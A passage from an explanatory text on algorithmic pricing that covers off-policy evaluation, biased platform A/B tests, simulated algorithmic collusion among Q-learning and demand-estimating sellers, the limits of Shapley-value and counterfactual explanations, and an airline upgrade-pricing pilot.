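Here n is the number of decisions, and yᵢ is the outcome of decision i, such as the number of rooms sold. P(aᵢ | xᵢ) is the old policy's probability of choosing action aᵢ in situation xᵢ, and P*(aᵢ | xᵢ) is the new policy's probability of choosing it.

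Suppose a hotel's software randomly charges 90 on 80 of 100 quiet nights and 110 on the other 20, selling an average of 55 rooms a night at 90 and 45 at 110. The manager wants to know how many rooms the hotel would sell if these proportions were reversed. Each night's weight is the new probability of its price divided by the old one, which is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for nights at 90 and 0.8/0.2 = 4 for nights at 110. The weighted sales are 80 × 55 × 0.25 = 1,100 rooms at 90 and 20 × 45 × 4 = 3,600 at 110. Dividing the total by 100 gives 47 rooms a night, the average under the new policy. The manager can also use the same records to evaluate a policy that charges 110 only on Fridays, because the weights can depend on circumstances such as the day of the week.

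The records cannot show what would happen at 130, because the old policy never charged that price and there are no nights to reweight. Estimates are also unreliable for prices that were rarely charged. If the software had charged 130 on 1 percent of nights, each of those nights would get a weight of 100 in evaluating a policy that always charged it. A sample of 100 nights might contain one such night, whose bookings would determine the whole estimate, and there is a 37 percent chance that it would contain none. China Lodging's software explored only discounts within one step of the best, so its records likewise cannot be used to estimate the effect of offering 30 percent off in situations where 10 percent looked best.

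Bottou and colleagues leave out decisions with very large weights and calculate how much the omission could change the result. This separates two kinds of uncertainty. The firm can keep collecting records in the same way if it just has too few, but it has to randomise more widely if the old policy rarely tried the relevant actions.

The main experiment varied the minimum score that an advert needs to appear above Bing's search results instead of at the side. For five weeks, the system multiplied this minimum by a random number that averaged 1 and usually lay between 0.52 and 1.74. The researchers used 22 million result pages to estimate how many adverts and clicks, and how much revenue, each page would have brought at other minimums. They also lowered the minimum by about 18 percent on separate traffic, and the measured results closely matched the estimates. Randomisation slightly increased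 the number of adverts above the results but had no significant effect on clicks or revenue. As expected, the estimates became much less certain for minimums outside the range the system had tried.

This is strong evidence that the reweighting works, but only for immediate effects. The estimates assume that users and advertisers do not react to the change. The check on separate traffic cannot test that assumption because Bing assigned each page at random, regardless of who was viewing it, so a user who saw too many poor adverts and learned to ignore them would affect pages in both groups. Advertisers might also change their bids. Bottou and colleagues recommend tracking signs of user and advertiser satisfaction, such as human ratings of how relevant the adverts are, alongside revenue.

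### When an algorithm decides who sees what

Companies that advertise on platforms such as Facebook and Google can use the platforms' own tools to compare two adverts. The tool randomly decides which advert each user is eligible to see, so the two groups start out alike. The platform's targeting algorithm then chooses which users in each group actually see the advert, and it chooses different kinds of people for different adverts, even during the test. Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, call this divergent delivery.

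They give the example of a landscaper who compares an advert about beautiful gardens with one about saving water. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 percent of nature lovers respond to the beauty advert and 8 percent to the water advert, while among craft enthusiasts the figures are 4 and 2 percent. The beauty advert does better in both groups, but its advantage is proportionally larger among craft enthusiasts, so the algorithm shows it to an audience of 80 percent craft enthusiasts and 20 percent nature lovers. For the water advert, these proportions are reversed. Overall, 5.2 percent of viewers respond to the beauty advert and 6.8 percent to the water advert, so the landscaper picks the worse one for her leaflets and website.

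She cannot correct for this, because the platform does not tell her which kinds of people saw each advert. Braun and Schwartz could see part of the problem in a 2018 recruitment campaign they ran with the City of Detroit, because Facebook reported viewers' gender. They tested 14 Facebook adverts, which reached 96,150 people. Women made up 52.2 percent of those who saw adverts for a domestic violence officer but 47.4 percent of those who saw adverts for a patrol officer, although the city had set the same audience for both. The differences are modest, and the study does not measure how much they distorted the responses. The people who saw each advert may also have differed in characteristics that Facebook did not report.

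Adding a group that sees no advert shows the effect of each advert on the people the algorithm chose for it, but the two adverts are still not comparable because the algorithm chose different people for each. A platform could show both adverts to the same mix of users during a test, but Braun and Schwartz argue that it has little reason to, because less precise targeting would cost both the platform and the advertiser money.

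An advertiser who only wants to know which advert does better on that platform, with its targeting switched on, can still use the test's result. According to the American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data* (2025), the problem is presenting such results as if they came from balanced experiments. Academic researchers do this too, and *On the persistent mischaracterization of Google and Facebook A/B tests* (Boegershausen, Cornil and colleagues, 2025) offers them guidance on running and reporting these studies.

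Tests of product features can go wrong in a similar way when the algorithms learn during the experiment. Johari and colleagues cite 2025 work by Li and others on comparisons of recommendation algorithms that train on shared data. Suppose a video site tests a new recommender that shows people unfamiliar videos to collect data on which ones they like. If the old recommender trains on the same data, it can recommend the videos that did well without having shown the ones that failed, and may look better than the new one. Li and others show that this can reverse the sign of the estimated effect. Training each recommender only on its own data would prevent this, but each would then have less data than if the site used it for everyone.

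## Why can the same high price have several causes?

Suppose a town has two hotels with 80 rooms each. Each hotel sells 96 − 0.5 × (its own price) + 0.2 × (its rival's price) rooms a night, and rooms cost nothing to provide. In the competitive benchmark, each hotel charges whatever earns it the most given the other's price, so both charge 120, sell 60 rooms and earn 7,200 each. If they instead choose prices to maximise their combined profit, as a single owner would, both charge 160, sell 48 rooms and earn 7,680 each.

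When both hotels charge 160, each has a reason to undercut the other. If one cuts its price to 128 while its rival stays at 160, it sells 64 rooms and earns 8,192, and the rival's profit falls to 6,656. An investigator who finds both hotels charging 160 every night therefore has to explain why neither cuts its price, and there are at least six possible explanations.

Higher costs or demand may have made 160 the competitive price. If providing a room costs 64 instead of nothing, each hotel's best response to a rival charging 160 is to charge 160 too, and each sells 48 rooms. The same prices and sales would maximise the hotels' combined profit if rooms cost nothing, so an investigator needs cost figures to tell the two cases apart. If demand rises instead, so that the 96 in the formula becomes 128, the competitive price is also 160, but both hotels are full.

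The owners may have agreed to charge 160 and programmed their software to do it. *Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2026) cites *United States v. Topkins*, a 2015 case in which sellers of posters on Amazon's marketplace agreed on prices and wrote code to carry out the agreement.

Both hotels may also buy price recommendations from the same supplier. If its software maximises its clients' combined profit, it will recommend 160 to each of them, even if the owners never speak to each other. Chica and colleagues cite a 2022 result by the economist Joseph Harrington that the design that is most profitable for such a supplier raises the industry's profit and leaves consumers worse off.

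Or each hotel's software may have learned to punish price cuts. A hotel that cuts its price from 160 to 128 earns an extra 512 for one night. If both hotels then charge 120 for two nights before returning to 160, the hotel that made the cut loses 480 on each of those nights, so it loses money overall.

The last two explanations involve no punishment. The software may have stopped experimenting before its results showed that 128 earns more than 160. Or each hotel may estimate its demand without accounting for the other hotel, and wrongly conclude that guests don't care much about price.

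### Why the law treats these causes differently

In the United States, collusion requires an agreement, according to Chica and colleagues. Owners break the law if they agree to charge 160, but generally not if their software arrives at 160 without any communication. Owners who share a software supplier may or may not be breaking the law. In its 2024 case against the software company RealPage, the Department of Justice alleged that competing landlords had coordinated rents through software that pooled their private data.

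In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) give two reasons why authorities are relatively lenient about tacit collusion. It seemed rare, because people find it very hard to collude without talking, and a remedy is difficult to devise. A court can forbid two owners to agree on prices, but it can't easily forbid each owner to charge the price that suits them best given how the other behaves.

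Harrington argues that authorities should identify collusion by strategies that reward high prices and punish cuts, not by the high prices themselves. By this standard, two hotels that charge 160 are colluding if their software has learned to punish undercutting, but are making a mistake if their demand models are faulty. The remedies would differ, since a better demand model might lower the price where the models are faulty but would not remove the punishment where the hotels are colluding.

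### Two sellers that learned to charge more

Sales records rarely show which of these causes produced a high price. For example, a study of German petrol stations linked pricing software to higher margins, but, as Chica and colleagues note, its researchers could not observe what the software had learned. Calvano and colleagues avoided this problem by building two software sellers and letting them compete in a simulated market, where the researchers could inspect everything.

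The sellers offer similar products, and buyers choose one of them or buy nothing. The researchers used a standard formula for such choices, called logit demand. If the sellers charge p₁ and p₂, the share of buyers who choose the first is

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

The 2 measures the quality of each product, and the 0.25 sets how readily buyers switch when prices change. Each unit costs 1 to produce. The competitive price is then about 1.47, and the price that maximises the sellers' combined profit is about 1.93. The sellers choose from 15 evenly spaced prices, from slightly below 1.47 to slightly above 1.93. Each seller remembers only the two prices from the previous period, so it can face 15 × 15 = 225 situations.

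Both sellers use Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. Each keeps a table with a row for every situation and a column for every price, 3,375 cells in all. The number in a cell estimates the total profit, now and later, from charging that price in that situation. After each period the seller updates the one cell it has just used:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit this period + δ × highest value in the next situation)

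In the main experiment the learning rate α was 0.15, so a new result counted for 15 percent of the updated value. The discount factor δ was 0.95, so a profit in the next period counted for 95 percent of the same profit today. At first the sellers chose every price at random. The chance of a random price then fell gradually towards zero, and when the sellers did not choose at random, they charged the price with the highest value in the current row. Each cell received about 20 random visits on average. A session ended when the price with the highest value in each row had stayed the same for both sellers for 100,000 periods.

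Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 such sessions and measured the result by the profit gain:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (joint-maximum profit − competitive profit)

The scale measures profit per seller, where 0 means that the sellers earn no more than they would under competition and 1 means that they earn as much as they would under a single owner. The average was 0.849. It stayed between 0.7 and 0.9 across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and how fast experimentation faded.

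Sellers can earn most of the extra profit well before they reach the joint-profit price, because profit changes little near the joint maximum. If two hotels both charge 140, halfway between 120 and 160, each earns 7,560, which is a profit gain of 75 percent. A profit gain of 85 percent therefore doesn't mean that prices rose by 85 percent of the possible amount.

High prices alone could still have resulted from a failure to learn, so Calvano and colleagues ran versions of the experiment in which punishment could not work. Sellers without a memory cannot react to a price cut, and sellers that give little weight to future profit lose little by their own measure when rivals react. In both versions, most of the extra profit disappeared. With a discount factor of 0.35, the profit gain fell to 16 percent, and a gain of up to 12 percent could arise merely because the exact competitive price was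 not among the 15 available. This is good evidence that the high prices in the main experiment depended on how rivals were expected to react.

The profit gain was 64 percent with three sellers and 56 percent with four. It was also somewhat lower when costs differed or demand varied at random.

The experiment is weaker evidence of how soon real firms would reach such prices. With mid-range settings, a session took 850,000 periods on average to settle, which would be more than 2,300 years for hotels that changed their prices once a night. The sellers' profits began to rise much earlier, and firms could train their software in simulations before using it. But what a seller learns with one rival is of limited use with another. When the researchers paired sellers from different sessions, the profit gain fell at first from 85 percent to about 20 percent, although it recovered in less than a tenth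 of the original learning time.

### Forcing one seller to cut its price

Once a session had settled, Calvano and colleagues made one seller cut its price for a single period, to the price that would earn it the most against its rival's current price. After that, both sellers followed their learned strategies. This forced-deviation test measures how a rival responds, whereas the hotel manager's coin toss measures how guests respond.

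On average over the 1,000 sessions, the rival cut its price in the next period, and both sellers then gradually raised their prices again. Prices usually returned to their original level after five to seven periods. In more than 95 percent of cases, the seller that cut its price first earned less total profit than if it had left the price alone.

Suppose both sellers had settled at 1.78, a common outcome, and one was then forced to cut its price. Whatever the size of that cut, the rival lowered its own price by about 13 percent, to roughly 1.54. The forced cut reduced the first seller's total discounted profit by 3 to 4 percent. After a small forced cut, both sellers went even lower in the following period. Calvano and colleagues argue that a simple drift back to the resting point would not explain this further drop, but that punishment would.

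Calvano and colleagues knew what each seller in their experiment was doing at every moment and what it would do in any other circumstance, yet they write that describing the sellers' strategies is "not straightforward". Each strategy assigns one of 15 prices to each of 225 situations, so the number of possible strategies has 265 digits. The strategies also differed a great deal between sessions, depending on what each pair of sellers had happened to try. The average of all the strategies was almost flat, with fairly competitive prices everywhere, so it did not show the behaviour that kept prices high. Even when the researchers averaged only sessions that had settled at the same prices, they found no recognisable pattern beyond a peak at those prices and lower prices elsewhere.

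The researchers learned more by studying each pair of sellers together. They drew a graph of how the two strategies lead from one pair of prices to the next, which an auditor could also do. In 92 percent of sessions, all 225 starting pairs of prices led back to the long-run prices. The graph summarises what the strategies do together, but it doesn't explain why a seller charges 1.54 in one situation and 1.62 in a similar one. The only explanation may be the history of the session.

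### Does the price war show collusion?

A fall in prices followed by a recovery can also come from a rule that does not deter undercutting. Suppose two hotels both charge 160, and each sets its nightly price by adding 10 to the lower of last night's two prices, up to a maximum of 160. An investigator forces one hotel to charge 128 for a night. Over the next four nights, both charge 138, 148, 158 and then 160, which looks like the end of a short price war. The hotel that cut its price gained 512 on the first night and lost only about 190 over the next three, so undercutting is profitable under this rule, and the rule can't be what stops the hotels from doing it.

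In *Artificial Collusion*, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) argue against Calvano and colleagues that non-collusive strategies can produce the same price pattern after a forced cut. This objection is convincing about the shape of the price path. But Calvano and colleagues also calculated whether the cuts were profitable, and in their experiment they almost never were. An investigator who repeats the test therefore needs to know profits as well as prices.

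Den Boer and colleagues also studied a version with only two prices, the competitive one and the joint-profit one. There are then four situations and 16 possible strategies, few enough to check every pair. They looked for equilibria, meaning pairs of strategies in which each is the best reply to the other. They found three:

- both sellers always charge the low price;
- both charge the high price until either of them charges the low one, and then charge the low price forever, which economists call a grim trigger;
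- both charge the high price if they charged the same price last time, whether high or low, and the low price otherwise.

Only strategies of the last kind both punish a price cut and recover from it. About 41 percent of 1,000 simulations ended with both sellers using this strategy, 2.4 percent with the grim trigger, and 3.6 percent with permanently low prices. The remaining 53 percent or so ended with strategies that were not best replies to each other. Den Boer and colleagues conclude that a substantial share of the high prices did not come from collusive equilibria. They also doubt that firms would want to use Q-learning, because it can earn much less than a simple alternative.

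Calvano and colleagues report a similar proportion for 15 prices, with only about half of their sessions ending in an exact equilibrium. Sellers that weren't making their best reply typically lost very little, and the average loss over all sessions was 0.2 percent of profit. Whether this counts as collusion depends partly on how close to an equilibrium the strategies have to be. A seller that could gain only 0.2 percent by changing its strategy has little reason to change it, so requiring an exact equilibrium seems too strict. A better objection to calling this collusion is that Calvano and colleagues do not report how many of their equilibria involved reward and punishment.

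Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, forced prices up as well as down and found that price rises also led to price wars. A price war meant to keep prices high should not follow a price rise, since a hotel that raises its price from 160 to 170 sends guests to its rival and gives it nothing to punish. In some cases the algorithms even settled on outcomes worse than competition and penalised departures from them. The software seems to learn to react to any unfamiliar price, including a price cut. Epivent and Lambin acknowledge that such behaviour is possible in equilibrium. A hotel that starts a price war after every change in its rival's price still makes undercutting unprofitable, even if no human cartel would behave this way.

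Calvano and others, in 2023 work summarised by Chica and colleagues, distinguish genuine from spurious collusion. Collusion is genuine if reward and punishment keep prices high, and spurious if the algorithms have merely failed to discover that undercutting would be profitable. The distinction is useful because it depends on what would happen to a seller's profit if it cut its price, which an investigator can in principle measure. Most of the collusion in the 2020 experiment looks genuine, judging by the profit calculations and the versions without memory, but this is not true of every algorithm that charges high prices.

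### Learning that stops too early

Suppose both hotels use Q-learning and every value in their tables starts at zero. By chance, both charge 160 on every night of a short trial period. The value of charging 160 after a night at 160 becomes positive, while the value of charging 128 stays at zero because neither hotel has tried it. After the trial, the software always picks the price with the highest value, so each hotel keeps charging 160 and never learns that 128 would have earned it 8,192.

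Chica and colleagues prove that two conditions are enough for a price to become permanent once experimentation ends. First, the price must have the highest learned value both in the situation where experimentation ends and in the situation where everyone has just charged that price. Second, after everyone has charged it, no other price may have a learned value above what the permanent price would earn forever. With a discount factor of 0.95, charging 160 forever is worth 7,680/(1 − 0.95) = 153,600 to each hotel, so that is the limit for every other price. Both conditions concern the learned values at the end of experimentation, which don't have to be accurate because the software will never test the other prices again.

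They also prove that this can happen by chance, starting from a table of zeros, and calculate a minimum probability. The minimum is tiny (at most 1 in 50,625 with two sellers and 15 prices) because it counts only the case in which both sellers draw the same high price throughout the trial. The true probability may be much larger, so the proof shows that lock-in is possible but not how common it is. The same argument works for any price that earns a profit, including the competitive one. Two identical pairs of hotels could therefore settle at 120 in one town and 160 in another because of a few random draws during the trial.

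Starting values can have the same effect. If the software begins with random values that favour 160 strongly enough, no sequence of trials will overturn them, as long as the learning rates added up over the whole trial come to less than 0.25. At Calvano and colleagues' rate of 0.15, the total exceeds that limit after two periods, when it reaches 0.30.

Real software that experiments widely is less likely to get stuck this way. Chica and colleagues say that after long experimentation, software gives undercutting a low value because it has learned that undercutting is punished, not out of ignorance. The design of the learning rule also matters. They cite a 2022 study by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes in which software that learned only from the prices it charged could sustain prices close to the joint-profit level. Software that also calculated what other prices would have earned, and updated their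 values, priced competitively. But a firm's own records often don't show what it would have sold at those other prices.

A learned table may also contain a punishment that the hotel never has to use. For example, the software might charge 160 until either hotel cuts its price, then charge 120 forever. This strategy, called a grim trigger, is an equilibrium if each hotel values tomorrow's profit at more than about 52 percent of today's, since (8,192 − 7,680)/(8,192 − 7,200) is 0.516. Another table might have the software charge 160 whatever the rival does. Chica and colleagues call this naive collusion, and it leaves undercutting profitable. As long as neither hotel cuts its price, both kinds of software charge 160 every night and leave identical records.

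Forced deviations can separate these two cases, but Chica and colleagues warn that tests for punishment can miss lock-in. These tests can also seem to show punishment where there is none. In the example with the short trial, a forced cut to 128 puts the rival's software in a state that has never occurred before, where all its values are zero, so it picks a price at random. If 160 is near the top of its range, the random price will usually be lower, and the average over many repetitions will look like retaliation.

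### Demand models that leave out the rival

Many firms use a simpler method than Q-learning. They repeatedly fit a demand curve to their own sales and set prices from it. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026) analyses markets where every firm does this and leaves its rivals' prices out of the curve.

Suppose the two hotels' prices have always risen and fallen together. When a hotel raises its price by 10, it loses 5 guests but gains 2 because its rival also raises its price by 10, so it sees a loss of only 3. It concludes that its demand is 96 − 0.3 × price. The best price for that curve is 160, which would also maximise the two hotels' combined profit. This is confounding again, with the rival's price as the hidden factor. If their prices have instead moved independently around 120, each hotel estimates the correct slope of −0.5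 and charges 120.

Prices can move together even if nobody coordinates them. In the model, each hotel first sets random prices for a period, independently of its rival. Suppose one hotel's prices average 90 and the other's average 100. Their best responses to each other's averages are 116 and 114, so when they start to optimise, both raise their prices at about the same time. This creates the correlation that makes guests seem less sensitive to price, which leads both hotels to raise their prices further. If their averages start at 140 and 150, both hotels begin by cutting their prices, which also creates a correlation. But if one starts at 110 and the other at 135, the first raises its price while the second cuts it, so their prices initially move in opposite directions.

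Baek and colleagues prove that the correlation persists once it has started. Suppose both hotels have been charging more than their own past averages, and the first hotel's price falls until it equals its average. Its new data then don't change its estimate of the slope, but its rival's average price is still rising, which brings the first hotel more guests and raises its best price. The first hotel's price therefore can't fall below its average. The same argument applies in reverse if both hotels have been charging less than their averages.

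The main result is that prices end up above the competitive benchmark if, during the initial period, the firms' average prices are either all above or all below their best responses to their rivals' averages. With two firms, this condition holds for at least a quarter of the possible combinations of starting prices.

When all firms start with the same average price, with very little random variation around it and a long time to adjust, their final price depends on where they started. Hotels that start between 120 and 160 return to their starting price, because they first cut their prices together and after that can never raise them above their past averages. Hotels that start below 120 or above 160 end up at 160. A pair of hotels that starts at 100 therefore ends up charging 20 more than a pair that starts at 140.

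Chance can also affect whether prices end up high. In one set of simulations, the competitive price was about 0.67 and the joint-profit price was 1. Both firms began with prices that averaged 0.66. About a quarter of the runs stayed near the competitive price and the rest ended close to the joint-profit price, although every run had the same software and market.

Baek and colleagues also simulated apartment rents using Boston data, with 801 representative rentals and 920 representative households. They treated each rental as a separate firm and assumed that observed rents were competitive. Joint profit maximisation would have raised most rents by roughly a quarter. After 50 periods of random prices and 450 of optimisation, rents were above the competitive level for a wide range of starting prices, though they stayed close to it when firms began near the observed rents. In further simulations,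 most of the increase came within 50 periods of optimisation, whereas Q-learning takes hundreds of thousands of periods to settle. Because current rents were assumed to be competitive, the simulation can't show whether Boston landlords are overcharging. The results do suggest that faulty demand models could raise prices quickly enough to matter to real firms.

The result depends on how firms experiment. More random variation during the initial period weakens the correlation and brings prices closer to the benchmark. Baek and colleagues also cite two papers from 2026, by Light and Wang and by Yang and others, in which firms keep changing their prices randomly and independently. Prices then return to the competitive level unless something else links the firms, such as correlated experiments or imitation. Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, who also described the spiral-down effect in airline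 ticketing, found in an earlier study that sellers with such models can end up charging less than, exactly or more than the competitive price, depending on their early data.

### High prices without threats

Firms can also reach high prices without punishing each other or using a faulty model. Baek and colleagues describe a result from *Algorithmic collusion without threats*, a 2025 paper by Arunachaleswaran and others. One firm commits to a no-regret algorithm, which over time earns about as much as the best single fixed price would have earned against the same rival prices. If the other firm then chooses a strategy that does well against this algorithm, prices end up above the competitive level.

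For example, suppose the first hotel uses a no-regret algorithm, and the second knows this and charges 125 every night. The algorithm has to learn to charge about 121, because that price earns the most against 125. The second hotel then earns about 7,213 a night, slightly more than the 7,200 it would earn if both charged 120, and the first earns about 7,321. Both hotels benefit at their guests' expense, though the increase is small in this example.

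Neither hotel threatens the other. The algorithm only adapts to the prices it encounters, as any sensible seller would, and the second hotel doesn't react to anything. If an investigator forced the first hotel to cut its price, the second would still charge 125, so the test would show no punishment for the cut.

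## Can explanation methods show why a system chose a price or an allocation?

Feature attribution divides one output of a model, such as a price, among the inputs that went into it. Most established explanation techniques work this way, according to *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (Cheng, Wang and Ghose, 2026). Suppose a hotel's software uses this rule:

price = 100 + 0.5 × (rival's price − 100) + 20 if there is an event in town

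Tonight there is an event and the rival charges 140. The event adds 20 to the base price of 100, and half the amount by which the rival's price exceeds 100 adds another 20, so the price is 140. To explain this price, the tool needs a baseline to compare it with, such as the average price. The rival charges 110 on average and one night in four has an event, so the average price is 100 + 5 + 5 = 110. The tool therefore has to divide a difference of 30 between the rival's price and the event. The rival's price is 30 above its average, and half of that accounts for 15. The event adds 20 tonight but only 5 on average, which accounts for the other 15.

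Many tools calculate these contributions as Shapley values, which come from the theory of how to share a group's earnings among its members. The tool starts from the baseline, switches the inputs to tonight's values one at a time, and notes how much each switch changes the price. It does this for every possible order:

contribution of an input = average over all orders of (price just after switching it − price just before)

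The order doesn't matter for the hotel's rule, because its terms add up. But suppose the manager caps the price at 120, and the baseline is an ordinary night with the rival at 100 and no event. If the rival's price switches first, it adds 20 and the event adds nothing, because the price has already reached the cap. In the other order, the event adds 20 and the rival's price adds nothing. Averaging the two orders gives each input 10. The explanation leaves out the cap because it isn't an input, even though the price would have been 140 without it.

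Shapley values are the only attributions that combine four convenient properties, as *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) explains. Two of these are that the values add up exactly to the gap between the model's output and its average output, and that interchangeable inputs get equal shares. Shapley values are slow to calculate, since a model with 20 inputs has over a million combinations of inputs to try. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a much faster method for models made of decision trees.

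The contributions also depend on the baseline. Tonight's price is 40 higher than on a quiet night when the rival charges 100, and each input accounts for 20 of that increase. Tonight's price is only 10 higher than at last year's event, when the rival charged 120, and the rival's price accounts for all of that increase. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) shows similar changes for several test models, and cites Google's advice to use a single case as the baseline only if it is an informative reference.

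These figures are all correct, but they leave out much of what the manager wants to know, including why the weight on the rival's price is 0.5. In the two-hotel town of the previous section, a hotel's most profitable price rose by only 0.2 for each unit its rival added. If a hotel there had a weight of 0.5, it might have overestimated how many guests compare prices, its software might have learned to follow the rival's price increases, or the supplier might just have picked a round number. The attribution would be the same in each case. It also takes the rival's price as given and doesn't show how many guests the hotel lost by charging 140.

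### Inputs that move together

The division becomes ambiguous when inputs are correlated. Suppose the rival always charges 140 on event nights and 100 on all others, which still averages 110. The hotel's rule then gives a price of 140 on event nights and 100 otherwise. A different rule, which ignores events and matches the rival's price, would give the same prices, so no one could tell from the hotel's price records which rule it used.

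Interventional Shapley values can distinguish the two rules. To measure the event's contribution, the tool switches the event on and fills in the rival's price from all nights, including those without an event. Under the matching rule, switching the event on doesn't change the system's price, so the event gets 0 and the rival's price gets 30. Under the original rule, each still gets 15.

Conditional Shapley values fill in the rival's price using only other event nights, when it was always 140. Whichever input is added first then gets credit for the full 30, and the other gets none. Averaging over the two orders gives each input 15 under both rules, so the event gets credit even if the software never uses it. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) gives a similar example and describes such results as misleading.

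The interventional version has a different problem because it requires the price for an event night when the rival charges 100, and no such night has ever occurred. The original rule gives 120 and the matching rule gives 100, but a trained model had no such nights in its training data, so its output may be arbitrary. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) calls the choice between the two versions a "catch-22".

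Researchers disagree about which version to use. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Janzing and co-authors recommend the interventional version for almost all purposes, while Aas and co-authors prefer the conditional one for risk management. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) suggests that the choice depends on the question. Loan applicants who want to know what would directly improve their chances need the interventional version, while the conditional one is better for studying a natural mechanism, such as how genes behave in a blood cancer. By that standard, the interventional version suits a manager who wants to know what her software did.

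Another option is to specify which inputs cause which. If events are specified as a cause of the rival's price, the tool can count only the order in which the event comes first, and the event gets all 30. But someone has to supply that causal knowledge, and *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes causal versions as less practical for this kind of work.

### What would have changed the price

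A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the inputs that would have changed the decision. For example, the hotel's price would have been 120 if there had been no festival, or if the rival had charged 100. Both statements are true, so the hotel can choose whether to blame the festival or its competitor, and a guest can't change either one.

Counterfactuals at least show which way to change an input, whereas attributions may not. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) gives the example of a score that equals one input minus the square of another. Someone whose second input is 4 can raise the score by lowering that input. If other people's values for it are spread evenly between 2 and 5, its Shapley value is −3, which seems consistent with lowering it. If they are spread evenly between 2 and 8, the Shapley value is +12, which could suggest raising the input, even though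 the person and the model are the same.

The statement that the price would have been 120 without the event assumes that the rival still charges 140. Suppose the rival uses the same rule, and each hotel responds to the other's latest price. Without the event, both would charge 120, then 110, then 105, and settle at 100. The explanation describes the hotel's software correctly, but it attributes only 20 of the price to the event, when the event accounts for 40.

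### Decisions that depend on later rewards

Decisions are harder to explain when a system plans ahead. Suppose the hotel has one room left, two days before the stay. A guest today would pay 100. The software estimates a 75 percent chance that someone tomorrow will pay 160, so holding the room for tomorrow is worth 120 on average. It therefore sets today's price at 160, and the guest leaves.

An attribution tool would divide this price between the inputs "one room left" and "two days to go", but the reason for the price is the software's estimate that waiting is worth 120. If the true chance of a sale tomorrow is 50 percent, waiting is worth only 80 and the software was wrong to turn a customer away, yet the attribution would look the same. The estimate also depends on what the software will do later. If the manager caps tomorrow's price at 120 and the chance of a sale stays at 75 percent,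 waiting is worth 90, and the software should sell the room today for 100 because of a cap that applies only tomorrow.

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers many ways to explain systems that learn by reinforcement, including Shapley values for a robot that operates a lever, explanations for traffic-signal control, policies written as decision trees, and searches for situations in which a system performs badly. A decision tree would show the manager when the software holds out for 160, but she would also need the expected value of waiting to judge whether it should.

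### Who gets the passenger, and who gets the loan

When a system allocates something scarce, the reason for one person's result may be a fact about somebody else. Suppose a ride-hailing system like DiDi's chooses the combination of drivers and passengers with the highest total score. Anna scores 10 with a passenger going to the airport and 8 with one going to the station. Ben scores 9 and 3. If Anna drives to the airport and Ben to the station, the total is 13. If they swap, the total is 17, so Ben gets the airport trip even though Anna's score for it is higher.

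Anna would have got the trip if Ben had been busy. This counterfactual explains why she missed it, whereas dividing her score of 10 among the fare, the pickup distance and later earnings would not. To calculate the counterfactual, the company has to run the whole matching again without Ben, so it must have stored the positions and scores of everyone involved at that moment. A change to either of two scores could also have changed the result, so there may again be several true explanations.

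Mortgage approval is simpler to explain if the lender judges each application separately. Cheng and colleagues trained a small language model on public American data on mortgage applications and lenders' decisions. The model generates its reasoning, then an explanation, then a decision. Training raised its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both wrong approvals and missed ones, from 0.723 to 0.897, close to that of good conventional models. Loan professionals and consumers preferred its explanations to those of the untrained model. However, a decision counts as correct if it matches the lender's, even if the lender's decision was bad. Readers' preferences also don't show that the stated reasons produced the decision.

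### Upgrade prices that an airline can publish

Some researchers make the pricing policy itself readable. This is useful to airlines because they publish their pricing rules in an industry format that allows only certain conditions, such as the route and the time of departure. *Counterfactual Optimal Action Trees (COAT)* (Drissi, Ettl and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that produces such rules for seat upgrades. One rule might charge $650 for a first-class upgrade on a particular route if the passenger books within a week of departure and the flight leaves before 11 a.m. on a weekday.

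COAT first uses a demand model to estimate how likely each past customer would have been to buy an upgrade at each possible price. An optimiser then looks for the set of rules with the highest predicted revenue, with each booking covered by exactly one rule. The airline allowed at most 50 rules per market.

Pricing with fewer rules is easier to read but can earn less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 percent of late bookers buy an upgrade at 200 and 8 percent buy it at 300, while 6 percent of early bookers buy it at 200 and 2 percent at 300. If there are equally many late and early bookers, the better single price is 200, which earns an average of 32 for each pair of one late and one early booker. Charging late bookers 300 and early bookers 200 earns 36 per pair.

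Drissi and colleagues trained the demand model on about 43 million records and tested the rules for 17 weeks in 2023. The airline considered it unfair to charge similar customers different prices at random, so the researchers compared 12 test markets with a weighted mix of 30 others whose earlier revenue had followed a similar path. They report that upgrade revenue per booking rose by 6.9 percent. The gain averaged 0.5 percent in the first six weeks and 8.9 percent in the remaining eleven. Those averages would give about 5.9 percent overall, so the published figures don't quite match.

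They also report a 16.4 percent rise in revenue per upgrade and a 0.6 percent fall in the share of customers who bought one. These two figures fit a 6.9 percent gain only if the fall was 0.6 percentage points, which would mean about 8 percent fewer upgrades per booking. The airline welcomed the drop because it left more premium seats to give loyal customers as free upgrades. Someone reading the rules would not learn about this effect on who gets the seats.

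The pilot shows that readable rules can earn more than the airline's old, fairly flat prices. But the airline didn't test the same system without the 50-rule limit, so we don't know how much the limit reduced earnings.

The rules also don't explain why an upgrade costs $650 instead of $600. The price depends on a demand model that combines many decision trees and uses information the rules leave out, such as customers' loyalty status. If most late bookers on a route are loyal customers who will pay a lot, the rule may set a higher price for every late booker, even though it doesn't include loyalty. In markets where prices had rarely varied, the model sometimes predicted that higher prices would increase sales, and the researchers corrected this using analysts' views of how customers respond. For prices the airline had never charged, the system extrapolated. The $650 may therefore reflect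 past purchases, an analyst's judgement or extrapolation, and the rule doesn't show which.

### Prices made of parts

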